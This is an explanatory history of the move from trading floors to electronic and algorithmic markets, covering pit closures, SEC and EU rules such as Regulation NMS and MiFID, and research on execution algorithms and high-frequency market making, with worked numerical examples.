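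New York's energy exchange, NYMEX, nearly became another. In 2005 and 2006 it opened trading floors in Dublin and London at its members' request, with Singapore and Dubai to follow. It had an electronic system but did little to promote it. In February 2006 the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic rival, listed a copy of NYMEX's main crude oil future and took 30% of the market within months. Gorham doubts that ICE wanted to put NYMEX out of business, because ICE's contract settled at NYMEX's price and could not have worked without it. NYMEX made a deal to trade on Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system. Two years later CME Group, the Mercantile Exchange's owner, bought NYMEX.

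| Date | Exchange | What closed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | MATIF, Paris | The whole floor |
| 1998 to 2000 | LIFFE, London | The Bund pit in 1998, the others by November 2000 |
| December 2004 | Winnipeg Commodity Exchange | The whole floor, which traded grain and oilseed futures |
| October 2012 | ICE, New York | The last options pits; most futures pits had closed in 2008 |
| July 2015 | CME Group, Chicago and New York | Nearly all futures pits, which had about 1% of its futures volume |
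| December 2016 | NYMEX, New York | The remaining options pits |
| May 2021 | CME Group, Chicago | Most remaining pits, already empty since March 2020 because of the pandemic |

Closing dates are a poor guide to when trading moved to screens. At the Board of Trade, screens overtook the pits about twelve years before the futures pits closed in 2015. The forty-four-year figure for the diffusion of electronic trading counts to 2015, so it includes a long period when the pits were still open but hardly mattered. A measure based on volume would put the end of the shift in Chicago around 2003.

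Rules also increased volume in some pits. CME Group used to set the official closing price of corn futures from pit trades, which gave traders a reason to use the pit whether or not it was the better place to trade. The pit's share of corn futures trading dropped sharply in mid-2012, about the time CME began to count electronic trades too.

### After the pits closed in 2015

Some floor traders fought the 2015 closures. They argued that the pit could handle trades that screens could not, especially the quarterly "roll" in Treasury futures (futures on American government bonds). In a roll, an investor sells a contract that is about to expire and buys the next one, often in a slightly different quantity. On a screen, one half of the trade may go through while the price of the other half moves away, whereas a floor broker can ask for a single price for both.

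Gousgounis and Onur (2016), in *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading*, tested this argument with the CFTC's own records, which identify every trade and trader. The pits' share of all Treasury futures trading approached 13% in the roll periods, and their share of trades that combined several contracts approached 80%. The pits had as much as 40% of livestock futures trading at the start of 2012, though this share had been falling steadily.

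Gousgounis and Onur then measured trading costs on the screens before and after the closures. They compared each trade's price with the average price over the previous five minutes, and counted the difference as a cost when a buyer paid more or a seller received less. If the average was 100.00 and a buyer paid 100.02, the cost was 0.02%. For most contracts they found no clear change. In lumber, however, costs rose around the time CME Group announced the closures, and became higher and less steady after the pits shut. Costs also seemed to rise for combined trades in ten-year Treasury futures on roll dates, as the floor traders had predicted.

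This is a conference draft without statistical tests, and the Treasury result rests on very few dates. The sample is also slightly biased against the pits, because by 2015 most of the trades that could easily move to screens had already done so. The draft still suggests that the remaining floors were useful mainly for awkward, multi-part trades and for small markets such as lumber. Most of the traders did not move with the orders. Of 72 people who had traded for their own accounts in the ten-year Treasury pit, 62 disappear from the data after the closure, though some may have come back under a new identification number.

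### The floors that remain

The derivatives floors that outlasted these closures mostly handle the kind of trade the Treasury brokers described. The best-known is at Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, where traders still stand in a pit to trade options on the S&P 500 share index. Thousands of these options exist at any time, with different price levels and expiry dates, and most seldom trade. A fund may want to buy two of them and sell two others in a single deal worth many millions of dollars. A floor broker can describe the whole package to a crowd of market makers and get one price for it.

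Cboe is also unlikely to face a rival like the DTB, because it holds the exclusive licence to list these options. In March 2020 it closed its floor because of the pandemic and ran the market on screens alone. It reopened the floor in June and moved to a new one in the Board of Trade's building in 2022. Outside shareholders had owned Cboe since 2010, so members voting to protect their own jobs can't explain why it kept a floor, though they could explain why Chicago's pits survived in the 1980s. BOX, an electronic options exchange, opened a trading floor in Chicago in 2017. In 2021 CME Group spared its pit for options on short-term interest rates, which also trade in complicated packages.

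Most futures expire once a month or once a quarter, but the London Metal Exchange's metal contracts can expire on any business day over the next three months, because a factory may need copper on a particular day. This leaves few buyers and sellers for each date. To bring them together, the exchange uses the Ring, a circle of seats where dealers shout prices for one metal at a time in five-minute sessions. The exchange suspended the Ring in March 2020 and proposed in January 2021 to close it for good, but smaller brokers and many of the firms that use the metal objected. The exchange reopened the Ring that September to set the official prices that industrial firms use in their contracts, and moved the setting of its closing prices to the electronic market.

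## 1997 to 2007: rules that opened American and European stock trading to machines

Share trading is less likely than futures trading to concentrate on one exchange. A trader who had bought a Bund future in London could not close the position in Frankfurt, because the two exchanges' contracts were separate, but a General Electric share bought on one exchange can be sold on another a minute later. A new stock market can therefore survive with a small part of the trading, as long as other traders can see its prices and trade at them quickly. Before 1997, most American customers could do neither on an electronic market. The SEC changed this in four steps over ten years, and the European Union made a comparable change in 2007.

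### Public quotes, new markets and prices in cents

In the mid-1990s dealers made the market in Nasdaq stocks, and their quotes were the only prices most customers saw. If the best dealers bid $20 for a share and offered it at $20¼, a customer who wanted to buy at $20⅛ could leave a limit order with one of them. The dealer had little reason to show the order, because showing it would halve the spread from which dealers made their money. Dealers could also post better prices on Instinet, which served professionals, and leave their public quotes unchanged. In August 1996 the SEC brought a case against the dealers' association over anti-competitive behaviour in this market, and a month later it issued the Order Handling Rules, which took effect in 1997.

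A dealer who held a customer's better-priced order now generally had to show it to the public, fill it or pass it on. A dealer who posted a better price on a private electronic network had to show that price publicly too, unless the network sent its own best prices into the public quotes and let outsiders trade against them. Networks that did so became known as ECNs (electronic communication networks). A program could now bid $20⅛ on an ECN, even if its owner was not a dealer, and the bid would appear beside the dealers' $20. Anyone selling could get 12.5 cents a share more by trading with the program.

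Regulation ATS, adopted in 1998, made it easier to open such a network. Under American law, any organisation that brings buyers' and sellers' orders together under fixed rules is an exchange, and an exchange must police its members and submit rule changes to the SEC for approval. The regulation let an "alternative trading system" register as a broker instead. According to the SEC's 2010 review of American stock trading, *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, such a system need not file rule changes or publish its fees. It must add its best prices to the public quotes only if it shows orders to more than one person and handles over 5% of the trading in a stock. A firm with matching software could therefore open a market and keep changing its design without the kind of approval that INTEX's founders had gone to Bermuda to avoid.

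In 2001 American exchanges, on the SEC's orders, began to price shares in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. The smallest possible spread fell from 6.25 cents to one. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares at that spread now earned $10 instead of $62.50, and needed more than six times as many trades to make the same money. Quotes also needed revising more often, because a price moving from $20 to $20.25 could now stop at 25 levels instead of four. People could not revise quotes that often, but software could do it at almost no extra cost.

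Smaller price steps also made it cheap to get ahead of another trader's order. To get ahead of a bid at $20, a trader previously had to bid at least 6.25 cents more per share, but now had to bid only one cent more. Showing a large order became riskier, which is one reason funds turned to execution algorithms.

Machines handled much of the trading in Nasdaq stocks before the SEC's largest reform. The SEC wrote in a footnote to its 2010 review that many ECNs and market makers filled orders in these stocks mostly automatically before 2002. In February 2005, the ECN Inet, which had grown out of Instinet, was the largest market that displayed its prices, with 25.3% of the trading, according to a National Law Review summary of an SEC staff memorandum.

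### A better price that a machine cannot reach

The floor still dominated trading in NYSE-listed stocks, partly because of a rule from the era of the 1978 network that linked the exchanges. An exchange in the network was not supposed to trade at a worse price than another exchange was showing, even if a person at the other exchange had to handle the order. An electronic market that could fill an order in a fraction of a second might therefore have to send it to a specialist on the floor and wait.

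The SEC proposed to change this in February 2004 and adopted Regulation NMS (for "national market system") in June 2005. Its central part, Rule 611 (the order protection rule), took effect in 2007. The SEC describes the rule in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a proposal to repeal it. A market must have procedures to prevent trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than a "protected" quote elsewhere. A quote is protected only if it is the best price on its exchange and an order can trade against it immediately and automatically, up to the full size shown.

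Suppose Exchange A offers 300 shares at $40.01 and another 400 at $40.02, while Exchange B offers 1,000 at $40.03. An order to buy 500 shares arrives at B.

If A fills orders automatically, B can't sell all 500 shares at $40.03. It can match A's price, return the order to the broker, or send part of it on to A. A broker who knows the rule may instead send A an order for 300 shares and B an order for 200 at the same moment. The buyer then pays $20,009, or about $40.018 a share. The broker may leave the 400 shares at $40.02 unbought, because the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, though the broker's general duty to get good terms for a customer might be a reason to buy some of them.

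If a specialist has to answer orders at A, B may fill all 500 shares immediately at $40.03. The buyer pays $20,015, which is $6 more, but avoids the wait. In January 2005 the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill a small order of this kind. In that time somebody else might buy the 300 cheaper shares, or the price might rise by more than the two-cent difference. A program working through hundreds of small orders for a fund would usually take the certain price at B.

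Under the new rule, a specialist who showed the best price in the country was no longer guaranteed the order if he was slow to respond.

Regulation NMS also limited the fee for trading against an exchange's best displayed price to 0.3 cents a share. Many exchanges passed most of the fee on as a rebate to the trader who had posted the quote. At a rebate of 0.25 cents a share, a program that bought and sold 1,000 shares at the same price through its own quotes made $5. Rebates gave firms that quoted by computer an income that did not depend on the spread.

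### New York's Hybrid Market

The NYSE already had an automatic service, Direct+, but it took orders of no more than 1,099 shares, and a customer could use it only once every 30 seconds. In 2004, after the SEC proposed the new rule, the exchange put forward a larger plan called the Hybrid Market. The SEC approved the plan in March 2006, and from October the NYSE gave machines full automatic access to its displayed quotes. The specialists stayed and could now quote through their own programs. If the price moved too far too quickly, automatic trading stopped and trading briefly returned to the floor.

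| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded a day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades a day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

These figures come from the SEC's 2010 review, and the 2009 averages cover January to October. The NYSE's volume fell much less than its percentage of trading. Multiplying that percentage by the daily totals gives roughly 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009, a fall of about a tenth. The growth in trading went to its rivals, and much of it was probably trading between programs, which the floor could not have handled however fast it worked.

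The SEC warned that the figures do not show whether investors were better or worse off. They also can't show how much of the change the rule caused. In March 2006 the NYSE merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and became a company with outside shareholders. That same year, the members who had defended the floor for decades sold their ownership of it, and the floor opened its quotes to machines.

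### Europe ends the national exchanges' privileges

Most large European stock exchanges were electronic long before 2007. Many had no serious competitor for trading in their own countries' shares, because the Investment Services Directive let governments require that investors' trades go through an official exchange, as France, Italy and Spain did.

The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), in force from November 2007, ended EU member states' option to require that share trades take place on an exchange. It also created a licence for "multilateral trading facilities", much as Regulation ATS had done in America. Instinet had launched one, Chi-X, a few months earlier, and others followed in 2008. Within a few years they handled a substantial part of the trading in the largest European shares.

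MiFID contains no order protection rule. A broker must take reasonable steps to get a client the best result, and may weigh price against costs, speed and the likelihood that the trade will go through. For trading programs, MiFID mainly changed where they could trade. They could already send orders to the exchange in Paris, but now they could compare its prices with a rival's and act on any difference.

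### One stock, dozens of markets

By September 2009 no market in the United States had as much as a fifth of the trading in listed stocks.

| Where shares traded, September 2009 | Share of volume |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 19.4% |
| NYSE | 14.7% |
| NYSE Arca, the former Archipelago | 13.2% |
| BATS | 9.5% |
| Other exchanges | 7.0% |
| Five ECNs | 10.8% |
| About 32 dark pools | 7.9% |
| More than 200 brokers and dealers filling orders themselves | 17.5% |

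Dark pools are trading systems that do not show their orders to the public, and large investors first used them to hide big trades. Larry Leibowitz of NYSE Euronext, the NYSE's parent company, told an SEC meeting in June 2010 that the market had gone in ten years from "a tightly controlled duopoly" to intense competition. He also complained that trading had become more fragmented and that too few firms were required to keep quoting prices.

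Eight exchanges traded American stocks in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006. By June 2026 there were 17, and the SEC had approved three more. The National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) attributes much of this growth to Rule 611. If a start-up exchange shows the best price in a stock, other markets must respect it, even if the exchange has almost no business. Brokers then have to connect to the new exchange, directly or through somebody else, and pay for its data. Gayed's investor newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) quotes an SEC estimate that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections.

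Rule 611 may not be the only reason trading is split among so many markets, since several markets in Europe compete for the same shares without it. But it probably keeps some very small American exchanges in business. Gayed, using the SEC's figures, reports that ten of the 17 exchanges each had less than 1% of the dollar volume in January 2026.

Regulators also hoped that protecting displayed quotes would persuade more traders to display their orders. Instead, the share of trading in NYSE-listed stocks that took place off-exchange, on systems that mostly don't display orders, rose from 13.0% in February 2005 to 47% in January 2026. For Nasdaq-listed stocks, the share rose from 29.4% to 51.9%. A reliable public price makes private trading easier, because a dealer can fill an order at that price or a slightly better one without posting a quote.

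Fragmentation made it much harder to trade without machines. A floor broker in 1970 walked to a single post to find the price of a stock. In 2009 a broker who wanted the best price for a large order needed software that tracked dozens of markets, estimated where orders were hidden and split the order among the markets. Speed also mattered more. Combining the exchanges' quotes into a public feed took roughly five milliseconds, a step that an exchange's own feed skipped, and some exchanges could respond to an order in less than one millisecond.

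### Did the rules cause the change?

The best evidence that these rules opened trading to machines comes from the New York Stock Exchange. Despite its spending on floor technology, a small order there still took ten seconds in 2005. The exchange opened its quotes to machines sixteen months after the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which the SEC calls an "important impetus" for the change. The exchange had put forward its plan before the rule was final, but the SEC's proposal was already public, so the rule could still have prompted the plan.

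Electronic trading in Nasdaq stocks was well established before 2005, but the ECNs had grown up under the Order Handling Rules and Regulation ATS. Instinet, without access to the public quotes, had stayed small for its first twenty years. Nasdaq is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the rules only ratified what competition was already doing. The SEC's 2010 review does, however, describe improving technology as a main driver of the whole transformation.

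Foreign exchanges are a more useful comparison because they automated without an order protection rule. Toronto became fully electronic in 1997, Tokyo closed its floor in 1999, and the Paris Bourse was already automated when Venkataraman compared it with New York. So a stock market does not need rules like the SEC's to replace its floor. But in most of these countries, one dominant exchange moved its own trading onto screens, with no rival taking that trading away. Competition between many fast markets came to Nasdaq stocks after 1997, and to Europe around the time MiFID removed the legal barriers.

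The American rules also removed a protection for the NYSE's slow quotes, which other exchanges had to respect under earlier regulation until 2007. When Congress told the SEC to build a national market in 1975, it said it expected the market to develop through competition "as unnecessary regulatory restrictions are removed". Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, cited that passage in a 2025 speech that Mondo Visione published.

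Regulation probably delayed the automation of trading in NYSE stocks for years and then determined when it happened. The NYSE would probably have automated even without the 2005 rule, because its customers could compare it with Nasdaq's markets and its members were ready to sell, but how much longer that would have taken is a guess. Regulation had less influence on whether machines would take over than on the form of the new market, which had many linked exchanges and depended on routing software.

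### The SEC reconsiders, 2025 to 2026

The SEC adopted Rule 611 by three votes to two, according to Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Atkins and the other dissenting commissioner argued that the rule would restrict competition and that the SEC should instead work on access to quotes and on brokers' duties to customers. Atkins returned as chairman in 2025, and the SEC held public discussions of the rule that September and December.

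On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, along with Rule 610(e), which discourages traders from posting a bid equal to or above another market's offer. Its main argument is that brokers no longer need a rule to make them look for the best price, because they now have fast connections to every market and a legal duty to seek the best terms. It also expects repeal to cut costs and slow the growth in the number of exchanges. According to Gayed, the SEC estimates the total benefit at between $54 million and $77 million a year, which is small for a market of this size, and concedes that some customers' orders could get worse prices.

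The trading firm Jane Street and the retail broker Robinhood had criticised the rule in letters to the SEC in 2025. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, and five Democratic senators asked the SEC to keep it. SIFMA (2026), the association of brokers and asset managers, supported having fewer markets and less complexity but warned that other rules depend on the two that would be repealed. In a statement published by Mondo Visione, Commissioner Hester Peirce asked the SEC's economists how they would measure the effect of repeal when so many factors affect a market's success.

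The SEC is also reconsidering other parts of Regulation NMS. In 2024 it decided to let some stocks trade in half-cents and to cut the maximum access fee from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share. It has since postponed both changes to November 2027, and its staff are reviewing them again. In October 2026 Jamie Selway, who runs the SEC's trading division, said that the agency had received about 1,200 comments and that a decision on Rule 611 would in all likelihood come in the first quarter of 2027. He expected his staff's recommendations on fees and price steps at the same time. On 20 November, according to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, another part of the regulation, and to take direct control of the database of orders and trades that the exchanges and the brokers' regulator run under that rule. By early December the commissioners had not held a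 final vote on Rule 611.

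## 2000 to 2010: algorithms take over order execution and market making

As exchanges opened their quotes to machines, brokers and trading firms wrote programs, some to execute funds' large orders and others to make markets. These programs did almost none of the trading in American shares in the late 1990s. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) cites an estimate that they did about a third of it by 2007.

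### Buying 30,000 shares in a day

Before execution algorithms, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares could ask a dealer to find a seller for the whole amount, or hire a floor broker to buy a little at a time through the day. Hendershott and colleagues describe execution algorithms as a cheaper way to do the floor broker's job. By 2008 nearly every large brokerage offered its clients a set of them.

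The fund needs some way to judge the result. The most common yardstick is VWAP, the volume-weighted average price:

VWAP = total money paid for the stock that day ÷ total shares traded that day

*Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (2015) compares the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) with other benchmarks that a broker and client might agree on. If the client judges a broker by the closing price, for example, the broker may profit by pushing that price up or down with late trades. VWAP gives the broker a reason to spread the order across the day, which also makes the order harder to detect.

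To match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), a program has to trade in proportion to the market's volume throughout the day. Volume tends to be heavy after the opening and before the close and light around midday, so the program bases its schedule on the pattern of earlier days. If a fund wants to buy 30,000 shares of a stock that trades about a million shares a day, the program aims to buy about 3 percent of the volume in each period.

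| Time | Usual share of the day's volume | Shares to buy | Average market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 10:30 | 25% | 7,500 | $100.00 |
| 10:30 to 12:00 | 20% | 6,000 | $100.20 |
| 12:00 to 1:30 | 15% | 4,500 | $100.40 |
| 1:30 to 3:00 | 15% | 4,500 | $100.40 |
| 3:00 to 4:00 | 25% | 7,500 | $100.80 |

In the first hour the program might send 75 orders of about 100 shares, an average of one every 48 seconds, and vary their size and timing to hide the pattern from other traders. For each order it can first post a bid and wait for a seller, which saves the spread. If it falls behind schedule, it pays the offer price. If volume follows the usual pattern and the program gets the average price in each period, the fund pays $100.36 a share, which equals the day's VWAP.

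If news at three o'clock draws 40% of the day's volume into the last hour, and the earlier periods get 20%, 15%, 10% and 15%, VWAP rises to $100.45. The fund then beats it by nine cents a share, or $2,700, through luck. If it had been selling, it would have done worse than VWAP by the same amount. *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) describes this risk, that actual volume will differ from past volume, as the main weakness of a schedule built on past volume. An instruction to trade 5% of each hour's actual volume, as in Third Way's Coca-Cola example, avoids the problem but makes the finishing time uncertain.

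Matching VWAP also doesn't guarantee a low price. The fund paid 36 cents a share more than the first-hour price of $100.00, or $10,800 more in all, even though the broker hit the target. The client carries the risk that the price will move during the day. According to *VWAP Execution as an Optimal Strategy* (2014), the VWAP schedule is optimal in a standard model for a trader who cares only about expected cost. A fund that fears a rise should buy sooner, though this will push the price up more.

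These schedules are simple enough to work out by hand, and they are still in use. *LEMs* (2025) ranks VWAP orders among the most common instructions from financial institutions. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) uses an even simpler schedule, which trades equal amounts in equal time intervals, as the natural baseline for judging newer methods.

### Earning a tenth of a cent a share

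Suppose a market-making program bids $40.00 for a stock and offers it at $40.01. The midpoint is $40.005, so each trade with an ordinary customer earns half a cent a share. When a better-informed trader sells to the program, the price soon drops, and the program loses 1.5 cents a share. If 80% of its trades are with ordinary customers and 20% with informed ones, it makes

0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 cents a share

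| Share of trades with informed traders | Profit per share | Profit on a million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 cents | $3,000 |
| 15% | 0.2 cents | $2,000 |
| 20% | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.1 cents | −$1,000 |

A fall from 20% to 15% doubles the profit, and a rise to 25% eliminates it. An exchange rebate of 0.25 cents a share raises the break-even point from 25% to 37.5%, so rebates matter greatly to this kind of business.

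The program usually can't identify who is on the other side of a trade, but it can track prices that tend to move before others. If the future on the S&P 500 share index jumps, IBM shares will probably follow. A program offering IBM at the old price should cancel that offer and post a higher one before somebody buys at the old price. Suppose that without cancelling, it would trade 100 shares, 80 with ordinary customers and 20 with informed ones, for a total profit of 10 cents. If it cancels in time to avoid half the informed trades, it trades 90 shares and makes 25 cents.

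After a fast firm cancels its offer, the informed buyer will take a slower rival's offer if one is still there. The rival's share of bad trades then rises, perhaps past 25%, and it has to widen its spread or stop quoting. One firm's faster cancelling can therefore drive others out, and this began the race to cut delay. This pressure is also why programs cancel most of the orders they post. A Nasdaq executive quoted by Hendershott and colleagues recalled that customers used to send about one order for each trade, and that the ratio had risen to 20, then 30, then 50.

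The example leaves out the risk of holding shares. A program that has bought more than it has sold loses money if the price falls, so it usually lowers both of its quotes to attract buyers and discourage sellers. If that works too slowly, it sells at another trader's bid and pays the spread itself.

Menkveld (2013), in *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, studied one large high-frequency market maker in Dutch shares. Chi-X, a new trading venue, began trading these shares in April 2007. Unlike Euronext, the established exchange, it charged nothing to change a limit order and paid a rebate when one was filled. The firm took part in 64.4% of trades on Chi-X and 8.1% of those on Euronext, and made about half of its own trades on each. In four out of five of its trades, another trader accepted the firm's quote.

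Menkveld's working paper *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* breaks down the earnings of one high-frequency trading firm. The firm made 1,397 trades a day in each stock, roughly one every 22 seconds. On an average trade it earned €1.55 from the spread after fees and lost €0.68 on the shares it was holding, for a net profit of €0.88 (the figures are rounded). It made money on positions that lasted less than five seconds and lost money on longer ones. So the firm was good at predicting the next few seconds, but it risked getting stuck with shares.

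At €0.88 a trade, the firm made about €1,200 a day in each stock before its other costs. With so many trades, it could probably tell within days whether a change to its quoting rules had helped. Menkveld's *High frequency trading and the new market makers* concludes that Chi-X's success depended critically on this firm, and reports that Chi-X became the largest share market in Europe in 2011.

### What happened when the NYSE automated its quotes

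Spreads in American shares fell during the 2000s while algorithmic trading grew, but the switch to prices in cents, new competitors and calmer markets could also have narrowed them. Hendershott and colleagues used a 2003 change at the NYSE to separate these causes.

Until 2003, clerks beside each specialist on the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best bid and offer by hand and barely kept up. The exchange replaced this with software called autoquote, which published a new quote whenever the order book changed. It introduced autoquote for six busy stocks on 29 January 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. Specialists still executed most trades by hand, so the main effect was that programs elsewhere received new prices sooner.

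The study covers 1,082 stocks over eight months and compares those that had autoquote with those still waiting for it on the same day, so a general rise in share prices, such as the one in early 2003, can't explain the result. Electronic messages, the study's stand-in for algorithmic trading, rose by about 50% in the most active stocks. Among the largest fifth of companies, the distance between the midpoint and the quoted price narrowed by 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and the distance between the midpoint and the price customers paid narrowed by 0.17 basis points. On a share at the group's average price of $45.90, these are reductions of about 0.23 and 0.08 cents.

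Hendershott and colleagues then split the cost of a trade into two parts:

distance from midpoint to price paid = market maker's revenue + price impact

Price impact is how far the midpoint moves against the market maker in the five minutes after a trade. If a customer pays one cent above the midpoint and the midpoint then rises by 0.6 cents, the market maker keeps 0.4. Market makers' revenue rose, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition from programs to cut it, and price impact fell by more than revenue rose. Programs were avoiding the bad trades, as in the worked example, and passing on only part of the gain to customers. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that few firms had good algorithms in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build their own.

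The staggered start makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of trends, although the exchange gave autoquote first to active stocks whose specialists liked new technology. For large companies, the direct before-and-after comparison is statistically very clear. The estimated effect of algorithmic trading itself is less certain because it relies on a weaker statistical link between autoquote and algorithmic trading (the F statistics are between 5.88 and 7.32, and economists usually want at least ten). For smaller companies, that estimate shows no reliable effect. The result is convincing for large stocks in 2003, but less so for the much faster markets of 2010.

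### What the fast firms know

*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) used a record of who was trading, which the earlier study lacked. Nasdaq supplied data on every trade in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, showing whether the buyer or seller was one of 26 high-frequency firms and which side had accepted the other's quote.

One study used a statistical model to split each second's price into a lasting part and a temporary error. If a fund's buying pushes a share from $40.00 to $40.05 and the price settles at $40.02, two cents of the rise are lasting and three are error. On the whole, high-frequency firms bought before lasting rises and sold when a temporary error had pushed the price too high. Their trades helped predict prices no more than three or four seconds ahead.

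It is hard to see how a company or a long-term investor benefits from prices reflecting news three seconds sooner. Correcting pricing errors is more useful, since trades made during an error happen at a bad price. Some of the firms' profits from trading on what they knew came from losses to the traders whose quotes they took.

High-frequency firms earned little per dollar traded. They made money after exchange fees when they accepted other traders' quotes. When others accepted theirs, they lost money before exchange rebates, and made money after rebates only in large stocks. Overall they earned about $0.43 for every $10,000 traded, or 0.17 cents on a $40 share. Brogaard and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about $5 billion a year across American share markets, assuming the firms did as well elsewhere as on Nasdaq. These figures are revenues before the cost of computers, data and staff.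 At Getco, a large market maker whose accounts became public in a merger, costs were about two thirds of revenue.

Themis Trading (2013), a brokerage that has long criticised high-frequency trading, called the Nasdaq data incomplete and subjective. Nasdaq chose which firms to label as high-frequency traders and could not separate the high-frequency desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results may not hold for the banks. Leaving out these desks probably affects estimates of total volume and profit more than the finding about prices, unless the banks' programs behaved very differently.

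Later research that included untraded orders strengthened the link between fast firms and prices. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2019), in *Price Discovery without Trading*, found that most new information enters prices when traders change their limit orders, before any trade, and that high-frequency firms submit most of these orders. An abstract of the research at Imperial College London attributes 60% to 80% of price discovery to these firms. This fits the losses on their quotes in the earlier study, because quotes revised in time can move prices without trading, leaving those revised too late among the ones that trade.

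### A few firms earn most of the money

*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) uses records that identify each trader in the E-mini, an electronic futures contract on the S&P 500. In August 2010, high-frequency firms made more than $23 million trading it. Most of this came from traders the study classes as opportunistic, and some came from institutions, small traders and slower market makers.

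*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) reports that the median firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3 over two years. The Sharpe ratio is a firm's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. If returns followed a bell curve, such a firm would lose money in about one month in nine. A few firms consistently earned a disproportionate share of revenue. They were faster than the rest and more often traded against other traders' quotes.

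A later version, *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017), measured each firm's speed and found that its rank against rivals explained large differences in performance. When a firm moved up the ranking by buying a better colocation service, which puts its computers closer to the exchange's, its results improved. This is better evidence that speed causes profit than a comparison of fast and slow firms, because fast firms may also be better run. It isn't conclusive, since a firm may upgrade when it is improving in other ways too.

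Another draft of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reports that new entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave, and that the industry stayed just as concentrated over five years. In most industries a late adopter can copy a successful technology and get much of the benefit, but a high-frequency trading firm that copied last year's system was still slower than the leaders, so waiting reduced its profits.

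### How much of the market

Published estimates of high-frequency trading's share of volume differ mainly because they define it differently. Jones's *What do we know about high frequency trading* describes firms that trade for themselves hundreds or thousands of times a day and typically hold a position for seconds or minutes. Nasdaq classified firms by how often their net trading crossed zero during the day, how long their orders lasted and how many orders they sent for each trade. The 26 firms that met Nasdaq's definition did about 42% of the trading in large stocks and 18% in small ones in 2008 and 2009.

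The 42% figure is an average over the two sides of each trade. If the firms' presence on one side were independent of their presence on the other, at least one of them would have been involved in about two thirds of the trades. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading rose from 21% of American share trading in 2005 to 61% in 2009. The gap between 42% and 61% may come from the banks that Nasdaq left out, small differences in counting, or both. If TABB's figures are roughly right, the share almost tripled in four years, during which Regulation NMS took effect. Commonly quoted estimates for later years are around half of American share volume. American regulators do not publish a regular count, so any current figure is approximate.

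### Large orders and bad days

Critics say that the narrow spread mainly benefits people who trade small amounts on quiet days. Programs might leave on bad days because, in the worked example, a market maker loses money on average once informed trades exceed 25% of its trades, and its sensible response is to cancel its quotes. Specialists had a duty to keep quoting in return for privileges on the floor, but the new firms have neither the duty nor the privileges. *Electronic trading and market structure*, written for a British government review, found that trading costs had fallen but become more erratic, and linked this to the disappearance of market makers with such duties.

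Brogaard and colleagues tested the claim on the 10% of trading days when each stock's lasting price changes were most volatile. High-frequency firms' share of trading rose slightly on those days, including their share of trades in which others accepted their quotes. The sample covers the 2008 financial crisis, so it includes days of severe stress. But the totals are for whole days, and liquidity can vanish within minutes, as it did on 6 May 2010. Daily totals would not reveal a program that stopped quoting for ten minutes and traded heavily for the rest of the day.

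A fund that buys a large block of shares pays more than the spread, because its own buying can raise the price. On 30,000 shares, a spread cost of half a cent per share comes to $150. If the fund's buying pushes the price up steadily by five cents over the day, it pays an average of 2.5 cents more per share, or $750. Programs that detect a large order and buy ahead of it would increase this second cost, a concern the SEC raised in its 2010 review. In a 2013 paper discussed by Brogaard and colleagues, Nicholas Hirschey found that buying by high-frequency firms in one second predicted buying by other traders in the seconds after it.

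Quoted sizes shrank under autoquote, but Hendershott and colleagues calculate that when spreads narrowed by 10%, the amount on offer fell by only about 4%. A large buyer still paid less overall unless the last 4% of the order cost more than three times the old spread. They also found that from late 2002 to 2005 one purchase became a weaker sign that another would follow, which suggests that execution algorithms were getting better at concealing large orders. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms on average traded against temporary price errors, the kind a large order causes, which should have reduced the cost of such orders.

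Malinova, Park and Riordan studied a natural experiment in which a new fee on messages led high-frequency firms to cut their activity sharply. Spreads widened, and trading became more expensive for small investors and others. Jones used evidence of this kind to argue against new restrictions in a review funded by Citadel, which runs a large market-making business.

The evidence that small orders became cheaper is strong. It is weaker for large orders, because exchange records don't show which small trades belong to the same order. A researcher who can't tell that 300 small purchases came from one fund can't measure what the fund paid for the whole order, and the brokers and funds that know seldom publish it. A two-year average can also hide a firm that corrects pricing errors most of the time but trades ahead of large orders when it finds them.

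## 2005 to 2026: the race to cut delay

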